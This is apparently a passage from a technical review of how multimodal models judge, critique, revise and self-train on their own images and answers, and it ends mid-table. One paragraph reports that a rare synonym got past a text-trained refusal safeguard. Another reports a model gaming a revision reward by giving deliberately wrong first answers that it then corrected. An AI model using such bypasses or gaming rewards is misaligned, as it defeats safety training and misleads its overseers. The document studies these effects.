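*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 646 questions that a model can answer in text or as an image, to compare its accuracy in each. In a counting question, for example, the model sees three ducks and two birds and has to swap the numbers, either by writing "two ducks and three birds" or by drawing them. GPT-5-mini graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 92 percent of a sample. The table shows percent accuracy.

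| Type of question | BAGEL, text | BAGEL, image | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, text | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, image | GPT-Image-1, text | GPT-Image-1, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 88.2 | 58.5 | 94.6 | 62.6 | 95.9 | 68.0 |
| Following instructions | 59.2 | 75.7 | 73.4 | 77.7 | 95.7 | 90.4 |
| Counting | 17.0 | 8.4 | 19.0 | 1.0 | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| Reasoning | 35.7 | 5.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 | 73.0 | 56.1 |

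Text answers were usually better than drawn ones, and on world knowledge GPT-Image-1 could describe nearly everything it drew correctly. But BAGEL was better at carrying out an edit than at describing the result. On 29 percent of the editing questions, it drew the correct result but didn't describe it correctly, while on 13 percent it described the result correctly but didn't draw it correctly. Counting was poor in both text and images.

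The study also computes a gap score from 0 to 100, using a statistical model that estimates task difficulty separately from model ability. This score can be misleading. EMU3.5 got 3 percent of the counting questions right in text and none in images, yet its gap score was 93. The plain percentages are easier to interpret and also show which ability is stronger.

### Training a model on its own judgements of its pictures

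If a model judges pictures better than it draws them, its judgements could help train it to draw better. *SRUM* (Jin, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tried this with two unified models, BAGEL and BLIP3-o.

1. BAGEL reasons about a prompt and draws a picture.
2. A separate segmentation model proposes boxes around parts of the picture, and BAGEL checks the boxes and matches them to the prompt.
3. BAGEL scores each box from −1 to 1 for its relevance and visual quality. This is the local score, R.
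4. BAGEL also scores the layout of the whole picture. The system rescales this to between 0 and 1 to get the global score, α.
5. The system saves the scores and trains the part of BAGEL that draws, while the part that judges stays fixed.

BAGEL draws by starting from noise and removing it in steps. The training measures the squared error between the direction in which the model would change the noisy image and the direction that leads back to the saved picture. It then weights this error separately for each part of the picture:

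weight = α × R + 0.5

A positive weight trains the model to reproduce a part of the picture, and a negative weight trains it not to. For the prompt "a microwave hidden by a horse", BAGEL scored the layout 1.0, the horse 0.95, the microwave 0.5 and the floor 0. The weights for the horse, microwave and floor are therefore 1.45, 1.0 and 0.5. The constant 0.5 keeps the model from drifting too far as it is trained for high scores, but it also limits the penalties. If α is below 0.5, every weight is positive, so the model is still trained slightly to reproduce even the worst parts of a badly arranged picture.

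T2I-CompBench tests image generation from prompts that combine objects, attributes and positions. Training raised BAGEL's score on it from 82.18 to 86.55, or from 84.46 to 88.37 when the model reasoned before drawing. The paper's headline gain, from 82.18 to 88.37, includes the effects of both training and reasoning.

Some of the gain may come from training on the model's own pictures, regardless of their scores. On T2I-ReasonBench, which uses prompts that require reasoning, training on the pictures without scores raised accuracy from 43.82 to 45.37, and SRUM raised it to 46.75. The scores therefore added 1.4 of the 2.9 points. On GenEval, a simpler test of objects, counts, colours and positions, SRUM raised the original model's average over the six categories by less than 1 point, while training without scores lowered it by almost 2 points.

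### Does the training judge resemble the benchmark's judge?

Qwen2.5-VL graded the pictures on T2I-CompBench. If it favours the same kinds of pictures as BAGEL, the gains could partly reflect that overlap instead of better pictures. Jin, Niu and colleagues also report results from older metrics built from specialised models. On the six categories that both methods cover, the average gain was 3.6 points with Qwen as judge and 2.5 points with the older metrics. With reasoning, the gains were 3.8 and 2.2 points. The researchers attribute the difference to the older metrics, which they say are poor at assessing relations between objects. That is plausible, but the scales also differ, so the gains aren't strictly comparable.

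BAGEL's own scores agreed more closely with the final grades than those of external VLMs, with a correlation of 0.58 compared with 0.43. This could mean that BAGEL judges more accurately or that it shares the grader's mistakes. However, training on scores from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, which belongs to the same model family as the grader, gave no advantage. It led to 88.01 on the benchmark, slightly less than the 88.37 from training on BAGEL's own scores. Human ratings of the pictures would be a better test.

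In UniCorn, a method from Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), BAGEL also writes the prompts. It wrote 5,000, drew eight pictures for each and scored them from 0 to 10, then trained on the best pictures and on text made from its prompts and judgements. The text was essential, because training on the pictures alone cut the model's score on a standard perception test from 1,685 to 311. The full method raised the T2I-CompBench score from 82.2 to 88.5 and the GenEval score from 78 to 82.

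When the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B built the training data instead of BAGEL, BAGEL did slightly better on two image-generation benchmarks and slightly worse on a third. On UniCycle, where a model answers questions about an image it has just generated, BAGEL answered every question correctly for 46.5 percent of prompts when trained on its own data and 40.0 percent when trained on the larger model's. But UniCycle may favour self-training, because a model can learn to interpret the peculiarities of its own images.

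GvU, the method that Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning to Generate via Understanding*, doesn't ask for a verdict at all. It shows the model its picture and computes how probable the model finds the original prompt as a description. If the prompt has L tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_L, then:

reward = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L)

Suppose the prompt specifies four cups. The model might give the word "four" a probability of 0.6 after a correct picture and 0.05 after a picture of three cups. If the other probabilities stay the same, this error lowers the reward by 27 percent for a prompt of 8 tokens, but by only 6 percent for one of 40. Training compares several pictures for the same prompt and scales their rewards by how much those rewards vary, so a small difference can still matter. In long prompts, however, other differences between the pictures can easily hide a wrong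 count.

GvU raised the GenEval score of X-Omni, another unified model, from 0.68 to 0.81. On GenEval++, which has harder prompts, the reported score rose from 0.282 to 0.404, although the category scores average 0.432. The concern about similar judges applies less here, because GenEval scores images with object detectors and GenEval++ with GPT-4.1, while the training reward is a probability from X-Omni itself.

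The counting score rose from 0.60 to 0.74 on GenEval, but the score for plain counting on GenEval++ fell from 0.500 to 0.400. The GenEval++ scores suggest 40 prompts per category, so the drop is only four pictures and could be chance. On GenEval++ prompts that combined counts with positions, the score rose from 0.150 to 0.525.

The researchers also trained a weaker version of X-Omni that understood images about equally well but generated them much worse. Its GenEval score rose by 0.29, more than twice the regular version's gain. The larger gain fits the idea that the training transfers ability from judging images to generating them, though a weak model also has more room to improve.

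### Drawing without being able to describe

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) had earlier proposed almost the reverse, that a model's ability to generate may not depend on a matching ability to understand, as a person's does. Its experiments with language and images supported this overall, though the results varied by task. The hypothesis is compatible with a model that judges its pictures better than it draws them. Even if it draws imperfectly, such a model may still understand less than a person who could paint a photorealistic street, since that person could also answer simple questions about the scene.

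In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) found a clearer case of drawing without understanding. They asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine well-known film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. The pictures failed about 6 percent of the requirements on a checklist, and the descriptions failed 45 percent. One description had Harry Potter holding a wand, but he holds a sword on the poster.

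Film posters appear online much more often than detailed descriptions of them, so the training data may explain the difference. To control for this, the researchers trained Janus-Pro and a smaller model, Harmon, to draw 600 invented faces from their names. Both models drew the right hair, eyes and accessories about three times as often as they described them correctly, and their text answers were barely better than guessing.

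The models also learned invented words for shapes, colours, patterns and positions, and could draw combinations they hadn't seen in training, so rote copying doesn't fully explain the result. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97 percent of its pictures, but did worse than chance when asked which position a word meant.

These tests measure recall, since the model describes a picture it can't see. They don't show that the model would misread the poster if the poster were in view. But a judge sometimes has to know what a picture should contain, and a model that misremembers the sword as a wand could reject a correct drawing.

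Modal aphasia can also defeat safeguards that work only on text. The researchers taught Janus-Pro to associate pictures of feet with the phrase "secondary balance units", then trained it to refuse requests for such pictures. It refused 89 percent of requests in ordinary words but only 24 percent of those with the rare phrase.

### What models can and can't judge in an image

A model can judge pictures better than it draws them and still judge them much worse than people do. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner* with ViVerBench, a set of 3,594 true-or-false items in 16 task categories. Experts created many of the false items by taking a picture and prompt that matched and making a small change to one of them. Half of the items are true, so guessing scores 50 percent.

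The best of nine leading VLMs, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 74.5 percent, while people scored 93.2 percent. If the rates of false approval and false rejection are equal, an approval from Gemini multiplies the odds of a match by about 3, and one from a person by about 14. All nine VLMs date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score closer to people.

The researchers also trained a verifier, OmniVerifier-7B, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They built 28,000 examples by changing a detail in an accurate prompt or painting over an object in a picture. They then rewarded the model for correct verdicts. The table shows percent accuracy for some of the tasks.

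| Task | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | OmniVerifier-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 98.8 | 87.5 | 50.4 | 74.2 |
| Objects | 93.8 | 76.3 | 53.1 | 72.8 |
| Attributes | 94.0 | 75.0 | 59.1 | 71.1 |
| Static physics | 92.9 | 74.6 | 52.9 | 51.7 |
| Counting | 91.8 | 69.8 | 46.7 | 56.6 |
| Mazes | 99.7 | 58.0 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| Dynamic physics | 81.8 | 53.2 | 47.1 | 61.8 |
| All 16 tasks | 93.2 | 74.5 | 57.0 | 65.3 |

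Training raised the overall score by 8.3 points, but by only 3.6 points on a stricter measure that also requires the model to explain correctly why a false item is false. Scores on objects, attributes and spatial relations kept most of their gains under the stricter measure, at 15 to 22 points each, while the gain on counting fell from 10 points to 2. Training on objects alone also helped with attributes and spatial relations, but training on mazes helped with little else.

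A better verifier improved generation only modestly. Using OmniVerifier to choose among ten pictures from the image generator Qwen-Image raised the GenEval++ score from 67.5 to 69.3 percent. Using OmniVerifier's explanations to edit a single picture over several rounds raised the score to 71.8 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for the same procedure using Qwen2.5-VL-7B without verifier training.

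Models judge best when the prompt names a property and the picture shows it directly, such as whether an object is present, what colour it is or which side it is on. Researchers can also easily make training examples for these properties by changing one word or one object. Small, blurred or partly hidden details are harder to judge, even when the prompt names them.

Exact counts are less reliable than the example of the cups suggests, especially in crowded pictures. In simple images, GPT-6.1, a newer model, does much better when it lists the objects and a program counts them. Physics, mazes and living things in a particular season are harder for a different reason. The prompt doesn't say what a correct picture looks like, so the judge has to work that out first and may get it wrong, just as the generator did.

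## Self-critique and revision of a single answer

The model answers a question, critiques its answer, and then answers again with the critique in its context. This revision can produce a new answer, while selection can only return one of the existing candidates.

Self-critique and revision require four abilities. Suppose a model counts four baseball players in a photograph of three because it included a bystander. It has to detect that "four" is wrong, locate the mistake, and produce a better answer. It also has to leave correct answers alone. A model can be good at some of these and bad at others, and final accuracy doesn't show which.

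### Repaired and spoiled answers

Revision changes accuracy only by repairing wrong answers or spoiling right ones:

change in accuracy = share of all questions repaired − share of all questions spoiled

Let A be the accuracy before revision, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × r − A × h

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. Its critic flags 16 of the 20 wrong answers and 16 of the 80 right ones, so it finds most of the errors and flags only a fifth of the right answers. The model then revises every flagged answer. It corrects 6 of the 16 wrong ones but makes 10 of the 16 right ones wrong, so accuracy falls from 80 to 76 percent.

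The repair rate r is 6/20, or 30 percent, and the spoil rate h is 10/80, or 12.5 percent. At 80 percent accuracy there are four right answers for every wrong one, so revision helps only if r is more than four times h. At 50 percent accuracy, the same rates would raise the score by almost 9 points. The critic is still useful at 80 percent accuracy, because a system that abstained on the flagged answers would be right on 64 of the other 68, or 94 percent.

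In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted how many wrong answers 29 open text-only models repaired and how many right answers they spoiled. Two Llama models show how much starting accuracy matters. Both repaired 35 percent of their wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B spoiled 19 percent of its right answers on GSM8K but still gained 25.5 points, because its starting accuracy was only 17.4 percent. Llama-3.1-70B spoiled only 5.4 percent on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but lost 1.1 points because it started at 89 percent.

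The larger gain is probably weak evidence about self-criticism. An earlier 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 77 percent on GSM8K with one sample in Brown and colleagues' logs, so something in the prompt or the answer format was probably lowering the first answers' scores.

Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. BoolQ mainly tests whether a model can detect its own errors, since changing a wrong yes-or-no answer always makes it right. Most of the models changed too many correct answers.

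### Knowing that an answer is wrong isn't enough

With more than two possible answers, a model can detect an error and still fail to fix it. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* on mathematics questions where a model picks which of four explanations leads to a given answer. Five language models changed their wrong choices about 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones, so they could detect errors to some extent, but their accuracy hardly changed.

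The researchers then told each model whether its choice was right, but not which choice was correct. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would correct 33 percent of its errors. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37 percent. GPT-4o matched the 33 percent expected from guessing, while Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B corrected only 17 percent. All five models kept at least 97 percent of their right answers, which accounted for much of the benefit of the feedback for the weaker models.

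Tao and colleagues conclude that a model can't reduce its uncertainty about an answer without outside information, but this is too strong as a general principle. For example, a model can find that x = 4 doesn't solve x³ + 2x = 33 by substituting it, without any outside information. The conclusion fits tasks where a second attempt just repeats the first, as it often does with images.

*VISCO* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) is the VLM study that separates critique from correction in the most detail. Human annotators marked the wrong steps in 1,645 answers from seven VLMs and explained each error. Twenty-four VLMs then critiqued the same answers. GPT-4o, the best of them, had an F1 score of 63 for identifying wrong answers and 57 for wrong steps, compared with 38 and 32 for guessing. When it also had to explain the error correctly, its score fell to 40. Models were worse at critiquing perception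 than reasoning, and they tended to treat every step after an early mistake as wrong.

Given the human critiques, the best models corrected more than 70 percent of the errors. This may overstate their ability to correct errors, since someone explaining that a number was misread will often write down the right one. When the models wrote their own critiques, the benefit was much smaller, and for nine models it was negative. *VISCO* measures this benefit as r − h, which isn't the change in accuracy. The invented example would score 30 − 12.5 = 17.5, even though accuracy fell by 4 points.

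The models in *VISCO* were also mostly correcting other models' work. GPT-4o's score of 28.8 with its own critiques comes partly from correcting answers by much weaker models, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o can repair its own errors.

Wu, Ding and colleagues improved the critiques by having the model turn each claim in a solution into a question and answer it from the image before judging anything. This raised r − h from 6.0 to 14.4 for InternVL2-26B and from 24.9 to 36.4 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. (They call the method LookBack, but it has no connection with Cho and colleagues' selection rule.)

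### Which vision-language models gained

*Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (December 2025) compares self-refinement with other ways of using extra computation. In self-refinement, the model criticises its answer and rewrites it until it finds nothing more to fix or reaches a limit. The table shows percent accuracy and the change from a single chain-of-thought answer.

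| Test and model | Single answer | Self-refinement | Change (points) | Majority vote | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.7 | 67.8 | −1.9 | 79.6 | 75.4 |
| MathVista, Mulberry-8B | 62.1 | 57.8 | −4.3 | 70.6 | 64.5 |
| MathVista, InternVL2.5-8B | 63.0 | 60.2 | −2.8 | 73.5 | 66.4 |
| MathVista, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.8 | 89.6 | +4.7 | 84.4 | 85.8 |
| MathVista, GPT-4o mini | 65.9 | 73.0 | +7.1 | 68.2 | 72.5 |
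| MMMU, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.1 | 37.6 | −0.5 | 45.2 | 47.1 |
| MMMU, Mulberry-8B | 39.0 | 38.1 | −0.9 | 40.5 | 37.1 |
| MMMU, InternVL2.5-8B | 45.2 | 40.0 | −5.2 | 42.9 | 43.3 |
| MMMU, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 67.6 | +6.2 | 62.5 | 67.6 |
| MMMU, Claude 3 Haiku | 36.7 | 42.9 | +6.2 | 38.6 | 43.8 |

Self-refinement raised the scores of every closed model and lowered those of every open model. The percentages are consistent with tests of about 210 questions each, which would make the losses 1 to 11 answers and the gains 10 to 15. Any one of these changes could be chance, but the split between closed and open models is hard to dismiss. The split does depend on the baseline, because compared with answers given without a chain of thought, self-refinement slightly helped Qwen and InternVL on MMMU and raised Mulberry's score by 9.5 points.

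The paper's explanation is that stronger models are better critics. But GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku both gained, even though GPT-4o mini was no better than Qwen at answering MathVista questions and Claude 3 Haiku was the weakest of the five models on MMMU. Their developers may have trained them to respond well to criticism, or the two models may have written more in each round. Without counts of how many wrong answers each model corrected and how many right answers it made wrong, it's impossible to tell whether the open models failed to find their errors or changed too many right answers.

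The paper also calls external verification the most reliable method for open models, but its figures only partly support this. On MMMU, choosing answers by a Gemini 2 model's scores beat choosing by the generator's own confidence for all three open models, though only Qwen scored higher than with a single answer. Majority voting beat the single answer in five of the six open-model rows, and best-of-N did so in four. On MathVista, majority voting beat best-of-N by 4 to 7 points for the open models.

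### Going back to the last supported phrase

In these experiments, the model criticises an answer only after finishing it. *Generate, but Verify* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents REVERSE, a method that checks each phrase of a description as the model writes it, so it detects and locates an error at the same time.

The researchers added three markers to the model's vocabulary. One opens a key phrase, one closes a phrase that the image supports, and one closes a phrase that it doesn't. They then made wrong versions of the answers in LLaVA's training data by changing a phrase, such as "a red plastic cup" to "a green glass bottle". Each wrong version ends at the "unsupported" marker. The training loss skips the words of the false phrase, so the model learns to flag such phrases without learning to write them.

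At inference, the system reads the probability of the "unsupported" marker each time the model finishes a phrase. If this probability exceeds a threshold, the system returns to the last supported phrase and samples again at a higher temperature, with a hint in the prompt about the suspect words. After 10 failed attempts it goes back to the previous sentence boundary, and after 50 it stops and returns the text with a warning. The threshold for LLaVA is only 0.003, because the model rarely gives the marker a high probability even after a false phrase.

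With this threshold, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions containing an invented object fell from 50 to 37 percent. On a separate test, the captions mentioned 52.2 percent of the objects in the image, up from 51.0 percent, so the method did not make them less detailed. A threshold ten times lower cut the share of captions with invented objects to 13.6 percent, but much of that improvement came from describing less, as the captions then mentioned only 26.9 percent of the real objects.

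Most of the improvement came from resampling. On the second test, training with the markers left the share of flawed captions almost unchanged (36.4 and 36.3 percent), while resampling lowered it to 30.5 percent. The researchers reviewed captions where the system had gone back and found no case where it had replaced a supported phrase with an invented one. Captions are an easy case, though, because a model can leave out an object it can't name correctly.

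REVERSE had mixed results on direct questions. On HaloQuest, a set of questions designed to provoke invented answers, it raised LLaVA's accuracy from 17 to 32 percent on questions with a false premise but lowered it from 40 to 32 percent on visually difficult ones, where the more cautious model withheld answers that might have been right. Part of the gain on false premises may come from a follow-up prompt that asked the model, when it returned nothing, to point out the false premise or the missing information. On yes-or-no questions, REVERSE brought no consistent benefit.

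### Learning when to rethink

To limit the damage from revision, Zhang trained a classifier to decide which answers to revise, using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8 percent without revision, 72.3 percent when the model revised every answer, and 86.0 percent with the classifier. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on causal inference, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 percent, but with the classifier it stayed at 56.1 percent. Zhang treats these results as exploratory, but they show that a method for deciding when to revise needs to be compared with both never revising and always revising.

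MOTIVE, a method from Zhu and colleagues, trains a VLM to make this decision itself. The model answers a question and then judges the answer under five differently worded yes-or-no prompts. The system averages the five probabilities of "yes" to get a reliability score and accepts the answer if the score is at least 0.5. Otherwise, the model tries again, given its earlier answer and the verdicts, for up to three answers in total.

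During training, an answer key gives each answer a label z, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. One loss trains each of the five judgements to match z, a second does the same for their average, and a third, (s − z)², penalises overconfident scores. Reinforcement learning trains the answers at the same time, with a small penalty for each extra attempt.

The baselines were the untrained model, a majority vote, two prompting methods in which the model checks its own answer, and three training-based self-improvement methods. Averaged over five benchmarks, MOTIVE raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 55.1 to 63.1 percent, while the best baseline reached 60.4. MOTIVE beat the best baseline by a similar margin on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B.

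Detection seemed to improve. For the 3B model, the share of decisions to accept or rethink an answer that were correct rose from 68.9 percent with ordinary self-verification to 77.5 percent with MOTIVE, though a model with more right answers also scores higher just by accepting them. MOTIVE used fewer turns per question than ordinary self-verification, averaging 2.29 against 2.58, so its lead over that method can't come from more attempts.

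It is unclear how much of the total gain comes from detection, because the controls that would settle this are missing or doubtful. The evaluation includes no version that always rethinks and no count of repaired and spoiled answers. The scores listed for reinforcement learning without the verification losses are identical to the untrained model's on all five benchmarks for all three models. Reinforcement learning on answers usually helps by itself, so some of the gain credited to verification may come from that training. The turn counts are also hard to reconcile with the reported accuracies. On ScienceQA, the 7B model averaged 2.09 turns out of a maximum of three, which would mean it rejected more than half of its first answers. Yet the untrained model already gets 85 percent of these questions right, and MOTIVE's decisions are supposedly 90 percent correct.

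In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained the revision step instead of the decision. They first added "Wait" after Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's answers, which changed 0.3 percent of answers from wrong to right and 0.2 percent from right to wrong. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that "aha moments" seldom correct a wrong answer. It also means that reinforcement learning has almost no successful corrections to reward.

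When a wrong answer followed by a right one received a reward of 1.0 and two right answers received only 0.75, the model started giving wrong first answers after correct reasoning and then fixing them. Ding and colleagues instead built examples by joining a wrong attempt to a right attempt at the same question, and at first trained the model only on the second part. The resulting model averaged 71.7 percent over seven benchmarks. Ordinary reinforcement learning had already raised the base model from 62.2 to 70.7 percent, so learning to revise added 1.0 point.

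### Why studies of revision disagree

In some studies, models revise only answers already known to be wrong. In *MM-OptBench* (2026), where VLMs turn text and images into optimisation problems for a solver, one round of self-revision raised Qwen3-VL-Plus's accuracy from 18.1 to 21.9 percent. The model revised only answers that the answer key showed to be wrong, so it couldn't make a right answer wrong. That may not matter much here, because so few answers were right at the start. Revising every answer would still have raised accuracy unless it spoiled more than 21 percent of the right ones. At a starting accuracy of 80 percent, the same repair rate would have added less than 1 point, even with no right answers spoiled.

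Gains that appear to come from self-critique can also come from extra computation. In *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), text-only models wrote eight solutions to a mathematics problem, refined each one over four rounds, and voted. This beat a vote over eight unrefined solutions in 18 of 20 comparisons, but it took 104 model calls instead of 8, because each round consists of a rewrite, a critique and a correction. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500, from 29.4 to 58.0 percent. Without the critiques it still reached 55.6 percent, so nearly all of the improvement came from rewriting the solutions.

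The gain from revision also depends on the task. Self-Refine, the 2023 method that made this approach popular, raised GPT-4's score for rewriting a text with the opposite sentiment from 3.8 to 36.2, according to figures reprinted in *Beyond Output Critique* (2026). GPT-4's mathematics score rose only from 92.9 to 93.1. Revision can't improve a mathematics answer that is already right and may make it wrong, while a judge of style can prefer a second draft for many reasons.

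The wording of the request also affects how well models revise. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions to revise the same BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one by the least, and the more forceful ones made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. In Tao and colleagues' study, models got worse at estimating film ratings from reviews when asked to agree or disagree with their earlier rating. The loss was smaller when they were asked to change the rating only if they found a specific error. The template in the five-turn loop on medical images, which always demanded a corrected answer, may have done similar harm.

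These differences explain most of the disagreement, and they leave the case for unaided self-critique fairly weak. The best evidence for self-critique comes from the closed models in the December 2025 study, which gained more from refinement than from a vote, but nobody has shown how many of their errors the critiques found. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that the strongest multimodal systems use outside evidence, such as an object detector or retrieved documents, instead of relying on the model's own judgement. However, that evidence has to be relevant to the likely error. In *MM-OptBench*, showing the model its solver's output and error messages added only 0.1 to 1.3 points beyond self-revision alone, perhaps because a program based on a misread diagram can still run without errors.

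## Training a model on answers it has selected itself

Selection and revision improve one answer at a time, so the system must repeat the extra computation for every new question. A developer can instead train the model on the answers that its own checks select, so that it gives such answers at the first attempt. This training also teaches the model any mistakes that the checks miss.

In each round of training, the model samples several answers to every question in a training set and scores them. The system keeps the best-scoring answers, or gives them more weight than the rest, and trains the model to produce answers in those proportions. The updated model starts the next round.

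Suppose a model answers two questions, one about a chart and one about the number of players in a photograph, and gets each right 40 percent of the time. When it checks its answers to the chart question, the model accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 60 percent of wrong ones. On the photograph question, it tends to repeat its misreading when checking, so it accepts 60 percent of correct answers and 90 percent of wrong ones. By the accept-or-reject formula, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.5 on the chart question and by 0.67 on the photograph question. This assumes that training copies the accepted answers perfectly and that the acceptance rates don't change.

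| Rounds of training | Accuracy on the chart (%) | Accuracy on the photograph (%) | Average accuracy (%) | Average coverage with eight samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 98 |
| 1 | 50 | 31 | 40 | 97 |
| 3 | 69 | 16 | 43 | 88 |
| 10 | 97 | 1 | 49 | 54 |

Average accuracy rises throughout, but the model almost stops giving the correct answer to the photograph question. After ten rounds, even a perfect verifier choosing among eight samples could raise accuracy by only about 5 points.

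### The formal definition

Song and colleagues describe one round of this process with three formulas:

J(f) = average over questions x of [average of u(x, y) over answers y from f]

f[w(û)](y | x) ∝ f(y | x) × w(û(x, y))

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û)]) − J(f)

Here the model f generates answers, and f(y | x) is the probability that it gives answer y to question x. The true score u(x, y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so J(f) is single-sample accuracy. The verifier g estimates that score as û(x, y), and w turns the estimate into a weight. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If the system discards answers below a threshold, w is 0 for those answers and 1 for the rest. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model corresponds to w = exp(û/β), where a smaller β favours the top-scoring answers more strongly.

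On the chart question, J(f) is 0.4. Of all the answers generated, 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 are correct and accepted, and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 are wrong and accepted, so accuracy after reweighting is 0.5 and the gap is 10 points. On the photograph, the gap is about −9 points. When f and g are the same model, the gap is the self-verification gain.

The gap is defined on the selected answers before any training, which matters because training can raise a score for other reasons. Two of Song and colleagues' models gained more in the first round than the gap predicted, because they had also learned to write answers in the required format.

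Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gap on each question by the distance from perfect accuracy. On the chart question, the relative gap is 10/60, or 17 percent. The headroom recovered measure divides by the distance to coverage instead.

### What the gap depended on

Song and colleagues ran the experiments in 2024, using only text. They tested Qwen, Llama and Yi models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly on the math datasets GSM8K and MATH. They used base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, so that such training wouldn't affect the results. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and checked each answer once.

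When models reasoned before scoring an answer from 1 to 10, the relative gap tended to grow with the computation used in pretraining (initial training on large amounts of text). For Qwen-1.5 on GSM8K, it rose from about zero with 0.5 billion parameters to 15 percent with 72 billion. Song and colleagues call the growth monotonic and suggest that the relative gap is linear in the logarithm of the computation, but the gap was smaller with 7 billion parameters (5.5 percent) than with 4 billion (6.9 percent). The plain gap was about 2 points in all Qwen-1.5 models with 4 billion or more parameters, since larger models had fewer errors left to remove. The chat versions of Qwen-1.5 didn't follow the trend, so it may not apply to the models that people use.

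The gap also depended on the task. On trivia questions, it was below 1 point for every Qwen-2 model. On small sudoku puzzles, most models gained nothing, but filtering raised Qwen-2-72B's accuracy from 8.8 to 25.8 percent. Song and colleagues concluded that checking adds little for facts, because a model either learned the fact or didn't. Davidson and colleagues later found that their models could often recognise facts they couldn't recall, which complicates that conclusion.

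On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of training, about equally fast for small and large models. Single-sample accuracy rose, but coverage with many samples fell. Coverage still fell when a 72-billion-parameter model checked a 7-billion-parameter model's answers, but not when the training data was selected using an answer key. Song and colleagues attribute the loss of coverage to wrong answers that the verifier approves, as in the photograph example.

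### When the most common answer becomes the label

Many systems take a majority vote among the model's answers, treat the winner as correct without checking it, and reward each sample that agrees. If the winning answer is wrong, training makes the model give it more often. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this feedback can eliminate the correct answer, and reports that wrong majorities were much more frequent on harder tests.

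In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a text-only study, the accuracy of majority-vote labels improved briefly and then fell almost to zero. The reward stayed uninformative because a model can earn it just by agreeing with itself. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that the outcome depends on the model and the subject. Training on majority votes was stable for a small mathematics model on MATH but collapsed for a general model of the same size on science questions.

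A wrong label doesn't always do lasting damage. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the label errors across a whole batch of questions push the model in a common direction. Errors can partly cancel out if they are scattered, but not if they come from a shared misreading. According to the paper, it is unsettled when training without labels works.

The same problem occurs with images. In *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025), training a small VLM on its own consensus answers lowered its accuracy, possibly because its answers were too similar for a vote to correct. In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (Heakl, Choi and colleagues, 2026), people checked the labels for 500 model-generated questions about images and found that 24 percent of majority-vote labels and 18 percent of labels from a model acting as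 judge were wrong. The paper also cites an earlier system, VisPlay, whose label accuracy fell from 72 to 61 percent over three rounds.

In their alternative, the model converts each image into a structured record, such as a list of objects with their colours and positions. A fixed program then writes a question from the record and computes the answer, for example by counting the mugs. The model still acts as the checker, but it confirms only one short claim at a time. People judged 94 percent of the resulting labels correct.

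The method achieved this mostly by rejecting wrong labels rather than finding more correct ones. Out of every 100 questions, it kept 76, of which about 72 had correct labels and 4 had wrong ones. Majority voting kept 92, of which about 70 had correct labels and 22 had wrong ones.

Training on these labels raised Qwen3-VL-2B's average over ten benchmarks by 3.2 points, compared with 1.0 for the best earlier method. After three rounds the gain was 3.8 points and still growing. The loop isn't entirely self-contained, because people wrote the programs. It can also miss objects, because confirming every mug in the record doesn't reveal a mug that the record left out.

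### Training the model to check

If weak checking limits the loop, training could target the checking itself. *Learning to Self-Verify* (Chen et al.) compares training on solving with training on checking, using three Qwen2.5 text models and 17,000 mathematics problems. One version of each model was rewarded only for solving problems. The other was rewarded only for correctly judging its own solutions, which were labeled using reference answers. The judging version received equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so it couldn't succeed by approving everything.

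The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests, and accuracy at judging solutions written by another model.

| Model size and training | Solving (%) | Judging (%) | Judging before training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
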